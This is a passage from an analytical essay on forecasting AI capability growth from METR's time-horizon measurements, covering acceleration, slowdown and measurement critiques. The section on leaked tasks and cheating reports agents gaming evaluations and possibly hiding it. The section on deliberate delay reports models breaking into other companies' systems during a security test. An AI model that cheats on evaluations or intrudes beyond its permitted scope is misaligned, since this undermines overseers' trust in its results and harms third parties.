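### How the AI Futures Model uses time horizons

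The group's next attempt, the AI Futures Model, was built around a milestone called the Automated Coder. An AI reaches this milestone if the leading company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecaster chooses the time horizon such a system would need, and the model uses METR's trend to calculate the effective compute required to reach it. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, scaled up to account for better methods. In the model, automation also speeds up research along the way, so effective compute grows faster as the milestone gets closer.

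The forecaster's choices affect the result a lot. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also lowered his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four. At that pace, the shorter required horizon alone brings the forecast forward by about six months. Together with newer data, these revisions moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

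By August 2026 the authors preferred a different input, coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it. They estimate how quickly (uplift − 1) doubles and extrapolate. An engineer who goes from working 1.5 times as fast to twice as fast has doubled it, from 0.5 to 1. This method avoids having to decide what an infinite horizon means. It also makes the forecast depend less on the scale argument and more on how much AI is speeding up AI development.

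### Agents that help to build agents

Research gets harder as the easy improvements run out, so feedback speeds up growth only if it raises research effort faster than the difficulty rises. Suppose, as before, that each doubling of the horizon needs 50% more research effort than the last. If AI helps companies double their monthly effort from one doubling of the horizon to the next, each doubling takes 1.5 / 2 = 75% as long as the one before, and growth is superexponential with r at 25%. If monthly effort grows by 50%, the doubling time stays the same. If it grows by 20%, growth slows down, even if the people using the AI find it very helpful.

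Cotra uses similar reasoning to estimate how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled the overall pace of progress. Progress comes from better methods and from more computing power for training. Suppose each normally contributes one unit a year. If computing power still contributes one unit, better methods must contribute three to double the total from two to four, so researchers have to improve them three times as fast.

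Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally and computing power is fixed, output grows with the square root of labour, so tripling output takes nine times as much labour. Cotra estimates that it takes four to nine times as much, which she raises to roughly ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. The agreement is encouraging, but self-reports are weak evidence, and Cotra's estimate would be much lower if experiments mattered less than she assumes.

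As long as the human workforce grows at its old rate, AI's contribution has to keep increasing just to hold progress at double speed.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The strongest evidence that this feedback has begun is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff had access to Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

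The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analysis methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other companies' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might be too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

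METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI and most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the evidence could help other developers. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public therefore has reasonable evidence that the pace changed, but must rely mostly on METR's judgment about the cause.

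A less dramatic explanation is that Anthropic may simply have got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI got a year earlier. nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), points out that the slope of OpenAI's ECI scores roughly doubled in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and then stayed about constant. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score across all companies had risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. If coding agents were transforming research everywhere, that line should be bending upwards by now.

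In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) grants that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos, the first of a larger class of models, and no change in the rate of progress. He argues that Anthropic's internal models rule this out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) refitted the same data and agreed that a jump alone didn't explain them, but found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep fit quite well. That would still be an acceleration, though smaller than METR's headline suggests.

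### Two further measurements

METR has also started to measure by experiment how much AI speeds up researchers. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

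That gain is from one model to a later one, so it can't be compared directly with Cotra's estimate of ten, which is relative to working without AI. It's large for two models released within months of each other. But this was a pilot on a single task with an obvious measure of success, and researchers also have to decide which scripts are worth speeding up.

The most striking recent break in a trend is in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports the log-perplexity of 13 of the company's models on OpenAI's own code, which the models hadn't seen. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February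 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast.

AI-assisted research could produce a break like that, but so could a backlog of human ideas. According to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026 it released a model, known as Spud, that its president Greg Brockman described as the result of two years of research. On this account, OpenAI applied two years of human ideas at once, with plenty of unused computing power, and the fast decline will end once that backlog is used up.

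It is also unclear how well the loss record reflects agents' progress. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss leaves out what models learn afterwards through reinforcement learning. Broader measures of ability have not departed from their trends in the same way. METR's tentative explanation for the mismatch, described in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how well they use longer outputs. Until someone tests that idea, the sevenfold figure shouldn't go into a forecast of time horizons.

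### The forecasts of November 2026

METR's assessment led the AI Futures Project to bring its dates forward sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took the assessment to mean that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Using several methods, they now mainly forecast the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the best human researchers and no AI.

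| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Linear extrapolation of AI's research taste (judgment about what to work on) | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Growth in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Growth in research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 (median) |

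After weighing these, all the forecasters expected the milestone to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

The February date is the least trustworthy. Even the most aggressive version of the model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 by November. The date is based only on the runs that reached that speed-up, which are few and unusual. Seeing a result that the model gave so little chance may also mean that the model is wrong. The authors acknowledge this and examine several possible faults. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May makes the date later.

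The other methods don't depend on those rare runs, but METR's report was still the largest single influence on the group's forecasts. If the true acceleration is at the low end of METR's range, the case for moving the dates is much weaker. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt, who is not a sceptic, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### How to tell a superexponential from a change of slope

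Time horizons alone will not soon distinguish exponential growth from faster growth. If the doubling time stays at 3.6 months, the horizon will be about 270 hours in November 2027. If each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, it will be about 390 hours. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.5 spanned a factor of more than four, so either result would be consistent with either curve. By November 2028 the first curve would reach 2,700 hours and the second about 37,000, but to measure horizons that long, METR would need tasks that take people years.

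The doubling time is more useful, provided METR measures it on a single task suite. If the slope changed only once, new models should scatter on both sides of the new straight line, whereas if growth is superexponential, they should keep landing above any line fitted to earlier models. With 10% reductions, the doubling time would fall to 2.1 months by February 2028. With the 5.5% reductions that best match the record since 2019, it would fall more slowly, and the decline would be much easier to mistake for noise.

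Other measurements could show which mechanism is at work. If agents are approaching an unlimited horizon, their success rates should rise faster on the longest tasks than on short ones, and the 80% horizon should start to lag behind the 50% horizon. If feedback from AI research is at work, uplift should keep growing with each new model. METR could check this by repeating its fixed-task experiment, ideally with a group that works without AI. nostalgebraist's explanation implies that Anthropic's progress should now settle into a straight line, as OpenAI's did after 2024. A second steepening at either company that no new training method or surge in computing power explains would be much better evidence of feedback than anything published so far.

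## The case that growth will slow down

Most forecasters who expect a slowdown accept METR's record of past progress. They argue that the pace since 2024 has depended on inputs that can't keep growing as they have, mainly companies' spending on computing and the share of it that goes to reinforcement learning. AI companies may also choose to slow down, and some have started to.

### The trillion-pound baby

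In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of around 16 hours, and alarmed extrapolations spread online. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, accused their authors of the "trillion pound baby fallacy". A baby may double its weight in its first four months, but it won't keep doubling every few months until it leaves for college. (A newborn of seven and a half pounds that did so would pass a trillion pounds soon after its twelfth birthday.)

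Marcus argues that very few processes that start by doubling keep doubling. Energy or chips might run short, for example, or companies might run out of gains from building tools around software tests. He also thinks that much of the recent improvement came from software added around the model, such as code interpreters and verification programs, rather than from larger models. If so, some of the growth will be hard to repeat, because adding a code interpreter to an agent is a one-time gain.

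The analogy is a good warning against extending a curve for decades, but it doesn't show when the growth will end. We know roughly when babies stop doubling because we have seen many grow up, but nobody knows what the limit on agents' horizons is, or whether there is one. Marcus's argument would have been just as sound in March 2025, when the best horizon was about an hour, and that horizon has since grown 27-fold.

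### Why an S-curve would not show yet

Growth that levels off usually follows an S-curve, and the early part of an S-curve is almost exactly exponential. The logistic curve, its standard form, can be written as

horizon = E / (1 + E / K)

Here E is the horizon that pure exponential growth would give and K is the ceiling. While E is much smaller than K, the denominator is close to 1 and the two curves nearly coincide.

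Suppose time horizons follow a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000 hours, or about six working months. When exponential growth would give 27 hours, the logistic curve gives 26.3 hours (27 / 1.027), about 3% less. No current measurement could detect that difference. METR more than doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or longer in TH1.1, from 14 to 31, partly to narrow its error ranges. Even so, the range for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from about half the central estimate to more than twice it.

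The next table continues the curves at a doubling time of 3.6 months, with a much lower ceiling for comparison. All horizons are in hours.

| Date | Exponential | Ceiling of 1,000 hours | Ceiling of 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 27 | 26 | 21 |
| May 2027 | 86 | 79 | 46 |
| November 2027 | 270 | 210 | 73 |
| November 2028 | 2,700 | 730 | 96 |

If the ceiling were 100 hours, agents would never reach a horizon of one working month, yet today's horizon would be only about a fifth below the exponential. A year from now, the 100-hour curve should be easy to distinguish from the exponential, but the curve with the higher ceiling would still be within the usual error.

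The doubling time gives little more warning of a slowdown. On a logistic curve, it grows in proportion to 1 / (1 − horizon / K), where K is the horizon's ceiling. With a ceiling of 1,000 hours, the doubling time would have risen only from 3.6 months to 3.7 so far. It would double to 7.2 months only when the horizon reached half its ceiling, around June 2028.

METR replies that it has seen no sign of slowing and that fitted ceilings are unreliable. Under the formula, a small difference in one model's score can change the implied ceiling greatly. Suppose a forecaster expects the next model to have a horizon of 27 hours, based on earlier models. The implied ceiling is about 340 hours if the model scores 25, about 700 if it scores 26, and more than 7,000 if it scores 26.9. If it scores 27 or more, the formula implies no ceiling.

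This is a good reason to distrust any fitted ceiling, though METR goes too far in calling the logistic curve a poor fit. A logistic curve with a high enough ceiling fits as well as an exponential. We can't tell from the time horizons measured so far which curve is right, so a forecast of a slowdown needs a specific cause and an estimate of when it will take effect.

### If computing power grows more slowly

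*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models what would happen to time horizons if companies' computing power, or compute, grew more slowly. It divides compute into training compute, which produces the models, and experimental compute, which researchers use to test new methods.

They assume that an agent's horizon depends only on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by a factor for better methods. It follows that

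growth of horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + growth of methods)

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Growth here means growth on a logarithmic scale, so going from a fourfold increase each year to a twofold one halves it.

They then assume that better methods come from experiments and get harder to find over time. To keep methods improving at a steady rate, a company therefore has to keep increasing its experimental compute at a steady rate, which gives

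growth of methods = k × growth of experimental compute

where k is larger if experiments are productive and smaller if ideas quickly become scarce. If a company also keeps the same split between training and experiments, both kinds of compute grow at the same rate, and the two equations combine into

growth of horizon = γ × (1 + k) × growth of compute

The horizon can grow in strict proportion to compute only if γ stays constant as language models get bigger. Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ has stayed constant, because horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which could not happen in this mathematical model if γ were changing.

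They estimate γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of about 0.95 for k at OpenAI. With those values, the horizon's exponential growth rate is 0.89 times that of compute. If compute quadruples every year, the horizon grows by a factor of 3.4 a year and doubles about every seven months, which matches the long-run record. If compute only doubles every year, the horizon doubles about every fourteen months.

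To check γ, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family were trained with the same methods but different amounts of compute. A single value of γ fitted all 30 data points well (R² of 0.91, or 0.95 after correcting for how efficiently each model used its training compute). But most of the horizons were estimated from other benchmarks, and the largest models fell slightly below the fitted line. The team does not consider the test decisive.

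#### A seven-year delay

One forecast estimates future compute from OpenAI's own spending projections up to 2030, as reported by *The Information*. On those projections, compute keeps growing at about its historical rate until around 2028 and then slows. Agents would then complete month-long tasks with 50% success in 2033, instead of in 2029 as the trend implies. At 80% success, the delay would be seven years.

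A slowdown delays harder targets more, because more of the doublings they require come after it begins. Targets that agents reach before the slowdown are not delayed. If doublings take seven months before the slowdown and fourteen months afterwards, a target that is four doublings away when the slowdown begins arrives 28 months late, and one that is eight doublings away arrives 56 months late.

The slight shortfall among the largest Llama and Qwen models would lengthen the delay. When the team allowed γ to fall as compute grew, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon rose from two years to seven.

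#### What the model leaves out

This model assumes that software progress does not reinforce itself. In its main version, only experimental compute improves methods, so a company with a million AI researchers would progress no faster than one with a hundred human researchers and the same chips. Whitfill and colleagues say their forecast holds only as long as compute is the bottleneck.

They also sketch a version that includes research labour. If OpenAI's staff keeps growing by a factor of 1.6 a year, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is this small only if labour keeps growing at a human pace. With the same estimates, if compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, research labour would have to grow almost sevenfold a year to keep the horizon on its earlier course. No company can hire that fast. AI systems doing research could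 conceivably supply such growth for a year or two, but sustaining it for a decade would be far harder.

In its 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR attributed most of the company's recent acceleration to AI assistance, so labour already appears to affect the pace of progress. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. This weakens the assumption that compute alone sets the pace, although the slowdown in compute that Whitfill and colleagues considered hasn't started yet.

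A bigger problem is that the seven-year figure assumes the old pace. At 3.6 months per doubling, the best agents would reach a one-month horizon at 50% success around September 2027 and at 80% success around May 2028. On OpenAI's projections, compute growth would only just be starting to slow by then, so most of the delay would disappear. The slowdown could still delay year-long tasks, especially at 80% success.

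Lifland and Kokotajlo, who forecast very fast progress, wrote in February 2026 that they expected growth in training compute and human labour to slow, and progress to slow as a result, before counting the effect of automated research. They disagree with those who predict an overall slowdown about whether automated research will make up the difference.

### Was reinforcement learning a one-time boost?

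The usual explanation for the faster doublings since 2024 is large-scale reinforcement learning. People who expect a slowdown accept this explanation, but add that companies can only switch to this kind of training once.

Suppose a company spends 1% of its training compute on reinforcement learning, and its total training compute quadruples every year. In the first year, it can increase the compute for reinforcement learning a hundredfold, which raises the share to 25%. In the second year, it can increase it at most sixteenfold, by giving reinforcement learning the entire budget. After that, compute for reinforcement learning can grow no faster than the budget, which is fourfold a year. If reinforcement learning produced the faster doublings, they should slow as its share of the budget levels off.

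The boost was large. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, which OpenAI released about a year later. The two models had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, but the comparison gives little evidence of how much further the method can improve models.

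The early-2026 forecast of a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 rested on this argument. The first check came in April, when Kokotajlo and colleagues found that Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 all continued the fast trend. Lifland, one of the three forecasters, shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.5. Kinniment and colleagues' November figure of 3.6 months also shows no slowdown, so the forecast can now be right only if growth slows in 2027.

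Gains from reinforcement learning may have slowed as predicted, while faster gains from pretraining hid the slowdown. OpenAI's pretraining began to improve much faster in early 2026, about when reinforcement learning was expected to reach its limits. If gw is right that this improvement came from a two-year backlog of research, it would be a one-time boost too.

A series of one-time boosts can sustain exponential growth for a long time if each one arrives before the last has faded. In that case, someone who correctly predicts the end of each boost will still be wrong about the overall trend. But this growth depends on companies continuing to find new methods with room to scale, and it could slow abruptly if the next one is late. Reinforcement learning alone no longer looks like a good reason to expect the old pace to return on schedule.

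### The cost of running agents

METR measures agents' horizons without limiting cost, letting each agent use more computing until its results stop improving. If much of the growth in horizons comes from spending more on each attempt, that growth could become too expensive to continue, or agents might reach long horizons well before anyone could afford to use them on long tasks.

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that over seven years the largest models grew 4,000-fold and the text they generated per task grew about 100,000-fold. Efficiency gains offset some of the added cost, so the net effect on cost was unclear.

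Ord calculates an agent's hourly cost by dividing the cost of a task at its 50% horizon by the time the task takes a person. If running an agent with a two-hour horizon on a two-hour task costs $20, its hourly cost is $10. If the hourly cost stays the same as horizons grow, agents cost a constant fraction of what people cost, but if it rises, the longest tasks become less and less economical.

Ord took his data from a METR chart showing how each agent's horizon rose with the money available per task. Horizons grow quickly at first, and the agents' hourly cost falls to a minimum that Ord calls the sweet spot. After that, each extra dollar adds less to the horizon. He places the saturation point where a 10% increase in spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

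At the task lengths where they were cheapest per hour, the agents cost between 40 cents an hour, for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and $40 an hour, for o3. The human engineers cost about $120 an hour. But the agents cost far more near the limits of their abilities. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour where its performance began to plateau, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full time horizon of an hour and a half. GPT-5 went from $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks to $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. Its cost per task therefore rose about 25-fold, from roughly $10 to $240, while the tasks became less than three times as long.

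Agents with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs at both their sweet spots and their saturation points. Ord concludes that there is moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and that practical use will fall further and further behind METR's trend.

He acknowledges weaknesses in this evidence. The chart covers only a few agents, and he didn't plot their costs against release dates. METR also estimated the prices of o3 and GPT-5 from those of o1, an unusually expensive model, so its estimates may be several times too high.

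A more serious problem with dividing a budget by a horizon is that the curve used to estimate the horizon also depends on the agent's results on much longer tasks. If a $40 spending limit lets an agent finish some eight-hour tasks, those successes can raise its horizon to two hours. Ord's method then gives an hourly cost of $20, even if the agent typically spends $2 on a two-hour task.

In METR's run data, GPT-5's successful attempts at tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of about $1.29, estimated from list prices. Successful runs near each frontier model's horizon cost roughly 3% of what a person would cost, with no upward trend from model to model. These figures may make agents look cheaper than they are, because the runs that succeed are often the cheap ones. But horizons grew about as fast when a task counted as a success only if the agent spent less than 1/32 of the human cost.

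Ord was right to ask for the cost figures, but the better data don't support his answer. Rising costs do not seem to have driven the growth in horizons so far, though they could still limit much longer tasks, for which there is little cost data.

### Deliberate delay

Companies can also slow down on purpose. OpenAI paused its own model training in the summer of 2026 after its models broke into other companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays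 next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety projects.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling a six-week pause "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A reader replied that Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and needed its chips for the next stage anyway, and outsiders can't easily tell whether that is true.

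Even a sincere six-week delay to a training run may have little effect on overall progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's modelling, it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, an estimate he thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small mainly because the company continues its research during the six weeks and can use what it learns when the training run starts.

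At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a delay of two to three days would lower the time horizon on any given date by less than 2%, which is too little to detect. Even if all progress stopped for six weeks, the horizon would be about 23% lower than otherwise, still well within METR's usual error.

Waiting periods should delay progress more, because they apply to every new model. Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research on more capable ones, and Amodei has proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, the estimated delay is about two months for the first and about three and a half to five months for the second.

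Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and estimated that the shorter wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays are modest because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. All of these estimates rely on one group's modelling, so they are not independent checks on each other.

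A lasting slowdown would take more than temporary changes of pace. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that these were a good first step but that companies needed predictable and verifiable limits. Lifland favours pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and seeking an international agreement, because he thinks making the risks very small would take many years. Such a pause could slow growth more than anything else discussed here, but whether it happens depends on political decisions that can't be predicted from past time horizons.

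Agreed limits could also slow one part of development while the rest continues. Pachocki has proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomes the data but sees drawbacks in basing limits on loss. Lorica explains that companies would have a reason to push reinforcement learning harder, and could use the wait to find better ways to train. If gw is right about OpenAI's two-year backlog, the company can recover the delayed pretraining progress within a few months of starting to scale up again.

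## The case that the measurements cannot support a forecast

People who expect growth to continue, speed up or slow down all start from METR's time horizons. Other critics doubt that the horizons are good enough for this, and their objections affect different parts of a forecast. If every horizon is too long by the same factor, predicted dates move only a little. An error in the doubling time shifts them more the further away the target is. If an hour of human time means different things at different points on the scale, a forecaster could predict the horizon correctly and still learn little about what agents will be able to do.

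### Too few long tasks

In 2025, the best agents' horizon rose from about one hour to almost five. TH1 had only 14 tasks that took people between one and four hours, so the measurement of that year's progress depended heavily on them. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in about 60% of its attempts at tasks of one to two hours, but its horizon was 59 minutes because it failed every attempt at the half-dozen tasks of two to four hours. Most of those were cybersecurity contests.

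TH1.1 has more long tasks than the old suite, but METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, compared with six in the old suite.

*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critique from April 2026, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 98% of the 82 tasks of under four minutes. These short tasks now provide almost no information about whether the model's horizon is 10 hours or 40, which is why METR's 95% interval for the horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. A METR researcher replied that the model's true horizon was beyond what TH1.1 could accurately measure.

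METR has a better answer to the complaint that its intervals overlap too much to tell one model from the next. Most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which all the models share. If two students sit the same exam and nobody knows how hard it was, their marks are a poor measure of how good either is, but they still show who did better. Thomas Kwa, the original study's first author, is more cautious. He writes in a January 2026 note for METR that the errors on comparisons between models are only a bit smaller than those on individual estimates, and that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. He also had no idea whether Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon was three and a half hours or six and a half.

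More long tasks would narrow the intervals, but they are slow to make. METR and Epoch AI built a set called MirrorCode, in which agents reimplement existing programs. Models had partly saturated it before it was finished.

### How much the analysis matters

When a suite has few tasks near an agent's limit, the horizon also depends on how METR fits the curve. Until March 2026, METR's software mistakenly applied a penalty that made every success curve slightly too shallow. Removing it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) then tested other reasonable choices, which changed the results most for Claude Opus 4.6, the best model at the time.

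| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12 hours |
| No task counted as longer than 8 hours | 10 to 11 hours |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | 9 hours |
| Correction for errors in human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, with the correction | 5 hours 20 minutes |

In the third row, a better record on short tasks gives a shorter horizon, which looks paradoxical. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so when an agent occasionally fails one, the fit can account for the failure only by flattening the whole curve. The flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and the horizon is a quarter shorter.

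The correction in the fourth row addresses a subtler problem, random error in the task lengths. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of its own estimates within a factor of four. The largest values in a set of noisy measurements are more likely to be too high than too low, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than METR thinks. To gauge the effect, METR added more random error to the human times, measured how much the horizons grew, and extrapolated back to zero error. The method is shaky, and METR couldn't rule out any reduction in the horizons from 0% to 60%.

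Other corrections would raise the horizons. METR leaves out failed human attempts, although someone who gives up after six hours has shown that the task can take longer than that. ErnestScribbler found that including failures raises horizons by 28% to 47%. Kwa defends leaving them out because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. He also notes that using the arithmetic mean instead of the geometric mean would make human times about 25% longer.

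So the critics are right that the level of the horizon is uncertain, and the difference between a 12-hour horizon and a 7-hour one deserves little weight. But a forecaster who starts from the wrong figure is off by less than one doubling.

### Who supplied the human times

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* is harsher, arguing that the data on human completion times are so poor that nobody can draw meaningful conclusions from the chart. METR recruited its workers mainly through its staff's professional network. For the 97 HCAST tasks in TH1, it had 286 successful attempts, or about three per task, often by the same people. METR watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

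Witkin also objects to how METR paid its workers. They received $50 to $100 an hour, so slower workers earned more. METR offered a bonus for success and another for the fastest person on each task, equal to the hourly rate multiplied by the average time everyone took. Witkin thinks workers had too little chance of winning the speed bonus to make hurrying worthwhile.

A rough calculation supports him. Suppose three people do a task that takes five hours on average, at $80 an hour, and the speed bonus is $400. Someone who takes an extra hour earns another $80, and loses money only if the delay reduces the chance of winning the bonus by more than 20 percentage points. Given how much people's times vary in METR's data, taking 20% longer would reduce that chance by only about seven points. The scheme therefore did reward working slowly, unless the worker could have spent the hour on another paid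 task.

However, if workers dawdle by the same proportion on every task, all the horizons are too long by the same factor and the doubling time doesn't change. Nor does it change if the sample is unusually skilled or unskilled by the same proportion on every task. Witkin answers that the errors probably vary with the length of the task. An expert saves little time on a five-minute task but may finish a long one several times faster than a capable outsider, as METR's own maintainers did on their code. If so, the long tasks are much shorter than METR reports, and horizons have grown more slowly.

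If METR overestimates how long its longest tasks take people, the measured doubling time is too short, and the error is larger over a shorter period than over the whole record. Suppose METR's times are correct for tasks of up to five minutes but five times too long for 12-hour tasks. An increase in the horizon from five minutes to 12 hours would then look like 7.2 doublings but really be 4.8, so the true doubling time would be about 50% longer, or 5.3 months instead of a measured 3.6. Over the whole record, from GPT-2's two seconds to 12 hours, the count would fall from 14.4 doublings to 12.1, which lengthens the doubling time by only 19%.

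Kwa makes the same distinction. He argues that the suite's task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, so even an error that grows with length could not change the long-run doubling time much. But he also reports his colleague Tom Cunningham's warning that METR could be misjudging the acceleration of 2025, because most of the longer tasks have no measured human completion times. This objection mainly affects the recent doubling time, which is the figure forecasters now want most.

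### Leaked tasks and cheating

A model may also do well on a test because its training data contained the answers. Witkin checked 35 of the task families in TH1's HCAST portion and found that about a third had public solutions. For almost another third, the problem itself was public.

METR answered by recalculating the horizons without the public tasks, which it puts at about 15% of TH1.1. Most models' 50% horizons rose or fell by 5% to 10%. Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, almost entirely because of the machine-learning research problems in RE-Bench. On four of those problems, the previous model had success rates between 0% and 50%, while Opus 4.6 had rates between 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at other tasks of this kind, so real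 skill is a plausible explanation.

Leaked answers therefore explain little of the trend, but AI companies can train for the tests without them. The HCAST documentation describes the topic of every task, and any task that a program can score can also be used for reinforcement learning. Kwa concedes that this makes it hard to build tests that don't overstate performance in ordinary work. To avoid the problem, METR would have to make more realistic training tasks than the AI companies do.

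Cheating during the test is harder to correct for. In TH1.1, METR changed or removed some tasks partly because they were easy to cheat on, but its reviewers still have to decide how to count suspicious runs. METR may underestimate an agent's ability if it counts a cheated run as a failure, since the agent might have been able to do the task honestly, and it overestimates that ability if it misses the cheating.

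The invented agent with the two-hour horizon, from the explanation of METR's method, shows how sensitive the result can be to a few runs. Suppose a reviewer finds that the agent cheated in its only success on the ten-hour task and in one of its two successes on the four-hour task. Counting both runs as failures reduces the 50% horizon to an hour and a half. It also makes the curve steeper, which raises the 80% horizon from 30 minutes to about 38, even though the results on short tasks haven't changed. Kwa lists this among the method's limitations. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit an agent's results on short and long tasks separately.

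Cheating at a steady rate would mostly affect the length of the measured time horizons. If newer agents cheat more often or hide it better, the measured doubling time would also be too short.

### Does the doubling time survive?

ErnestScribbler's November 2026 reanalysis is the best test of the doubling time. It accounted for failed attempts, small samples and tasks that no human completed, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

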